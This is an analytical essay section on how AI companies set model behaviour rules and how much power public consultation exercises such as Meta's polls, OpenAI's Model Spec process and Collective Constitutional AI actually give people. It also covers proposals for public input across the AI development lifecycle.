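In 2023, Meta held a deliberative poll of 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. Majorities accepted chatbots that remember past conversations or seem human, as long as users know about it. In both this poll and a later one on AI agents, Meta decided to build the product before asking people how they wanted it to behave. Meta did not have to change anything in response to either poll.

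### How companies justify their rules

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) gives several reasons for publishing detailed rules. The rules help outsiders tell whether odd behaviour is a mistake or a policy, which makes criticism easier, and they give OpenAI's staff a shared way to discuss and review changes. OpenAI also argues that greater intelligence can't replace the rules, because it doesn't determine how to trade one value against another. The company also doesn't want its models to pursue the good of humanity on their own. If they obeyed only instructions that OpenAI thought good for society, the company would be judging morality on a very broad scale.

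The October 2026 version goes further. According to a passage quoted in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a model undermines human agency if it privately decides what future society should choose. A model can help people reflect, but it shouldn't treat its forecast of their conclusions as a decision they have already made. This comes close to rejecting Yudkowsky's plan for an AI that acts on people's predicted wishes.

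Anthropic relies more on judgment. Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with the emphasis on character and virtue in Claude's constitution, which Anthropic published in a much longer form in January 2026. Anthropic's staff wrote it, with comments from outside experts. Anthropic uses it to ask Claude to accept the company's oversight during this period. Anthropic's stated reason is that current laws and norms make it responsible for training and overseeing Claude, not that it is especially wise.

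Both companies give sensible reasons for having principles, but weaker reasons for writing them themselves. Their legal responsibility makes it clear whom to blame or sue, but it doesn't give someone who disagrees with the principles a reason to accept them. Gabriel would also ask whether the process for choosing them was fair. Publishing the principles lets critics respond to them, but doesn't give those critics a vote. OpenAI began its 2025 exercise from the principle that "no single person or institution" should define ideal AI behaviour for everyone. Yet the company still writes the Spec and sets the limits within which developers and users can direct its models, as Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports.

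### How much power did they share?

The Democracy Levels framework, which Aviv Ovadya and colleagues published in 2025, ranks how much power a company gives the public over its decisions. At the lower levels, the company consults the public and then decides for itself. At higher levels, the public makes decisions that bind the company, and higher still, it can also choose which questions to take up. At the top level, the public also controls the rules of the process, so the company can't redesign it after a result it dislikes.

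By this standard, all the companies' exercises were advisory. Collective Constitutional AI came closest to a binding process, because the public's principles determined how Anthropic trained one model, but Anthropic kept full control of the model it sold. In OpenAI's exercise, public proposals had to pass an internal review, and proposals to change rules higher in the Spec's hierarchy were less likely to succeed. The public therefore had the least influence over the rules that users can't override.

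A low level of public control isn't always a fault. Few people need a vote on how cheerful a chatbot sounds, since those who dislike it can change the setting or use another product. It would also be hard to defend giving a thousand English readers, chosen by the company, binding power over everyone else. But a company could share more power without going that far, for example by letting an independent body choose the questions and promising in advance to adopt any change with broad support unless it published a reason for refusing. The case for binding decisions is much stronger when people can't avoid the consequences, as with a system that could attack strangers' computers.

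### Starting with whether to build

In *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) propose involving the public much earlier. They argue that developers make choices about values throughout a system's development, so the people it affects should have a say at every stage.

| Stage | What people could help decide |
|---|---|
| Authorisation | Whether to build the system for this purpose, and which tests it must pass |
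| Data | What material to train on, and what to exclude |
| Labelling | Whose judgments to collect, and what to do when they conflict |
| Design | How much to value a system that is easy to explain or uses less energy |
| Objectives | How to trade accuracy against safety, fairness and cost |
| Fine-tuning | Which values the system should follow |
| Release | Whether it has passed the agreed tests |
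| Use | Which sources it may consult, and how it should handle conflicting principles |

At the first stage, the public could refuse permission or set conditions. Bachmann and colleagues suggest setting numerical limits at the median of people's proposals, which reduces the influence of extreme or dishonest ones. If three people would accept error rates of 2%, 5% and 15%, the limit would be 5%, and the most cautious person couldn't lower it by demanding zero. This seems reasonable for the county services discussed in Snohomish but is less reasonable for a risk of catastrophe. If the three figures were the highest chances of disaster each person would accept, the most cautious person would face two and a half times the risk she thought tolerable.

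Experts would probably still make most design choices. The public could say what it wants from the design, either directly or through regulators and civil society groups. Bachmann and colleagues also want people to decide democratically how much weight each group gets, so that developers can't override them with technical arguments. That is sensible, but it brings back the problem of who gets to vote on the weights.

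Starting early answers the common criticism that public consultation becomes a token gesture once developers have made the main choices. *AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses* shows how people can lose influence even in a generous process. Over two years, 30 community organisations helped train a system that draws public spaces. Participants produced 634 ideas about what makes a space inclusive, and workshops reduced these to six criteria. People then compared pairs of images, and the developers used majority votes to turn the comparisons into training targets. Evaluators preferred the new model's pictures to the old one's but often gave neutral verdicts, which may have hidden disagreement or missing information.

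The pictures improved, so the process had some value. But people also need a way to challenge the categories, the counting method and later changes to the system. Participants in OpenAI's exercise couldn't do any of this. They ranked answers after the company had decided to build the models, written the Spec and chosen the questions.

The proposal fits a system with one job, such as sorting job applications, better than it fits a frontier model. Bachmann and colleagues assume that each use of a general-purpose system would need its own authorisation. Nobody could hold a vote on every use of a chatbot, and a dangerous model might cause harm during training or testing, before anyone had authorised any use. The public would therefore have to authorise the training of frontier systems.

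Bachmann and colleagues don't propose an institution to enforce the public's decision. Their mathematical model doesn't count the company as a stakeholder because the company ultimately controls what the system does. In practice, the company also controls whether the system gets built, so a public vote against building it would only be advisory unless a law made the company obey.
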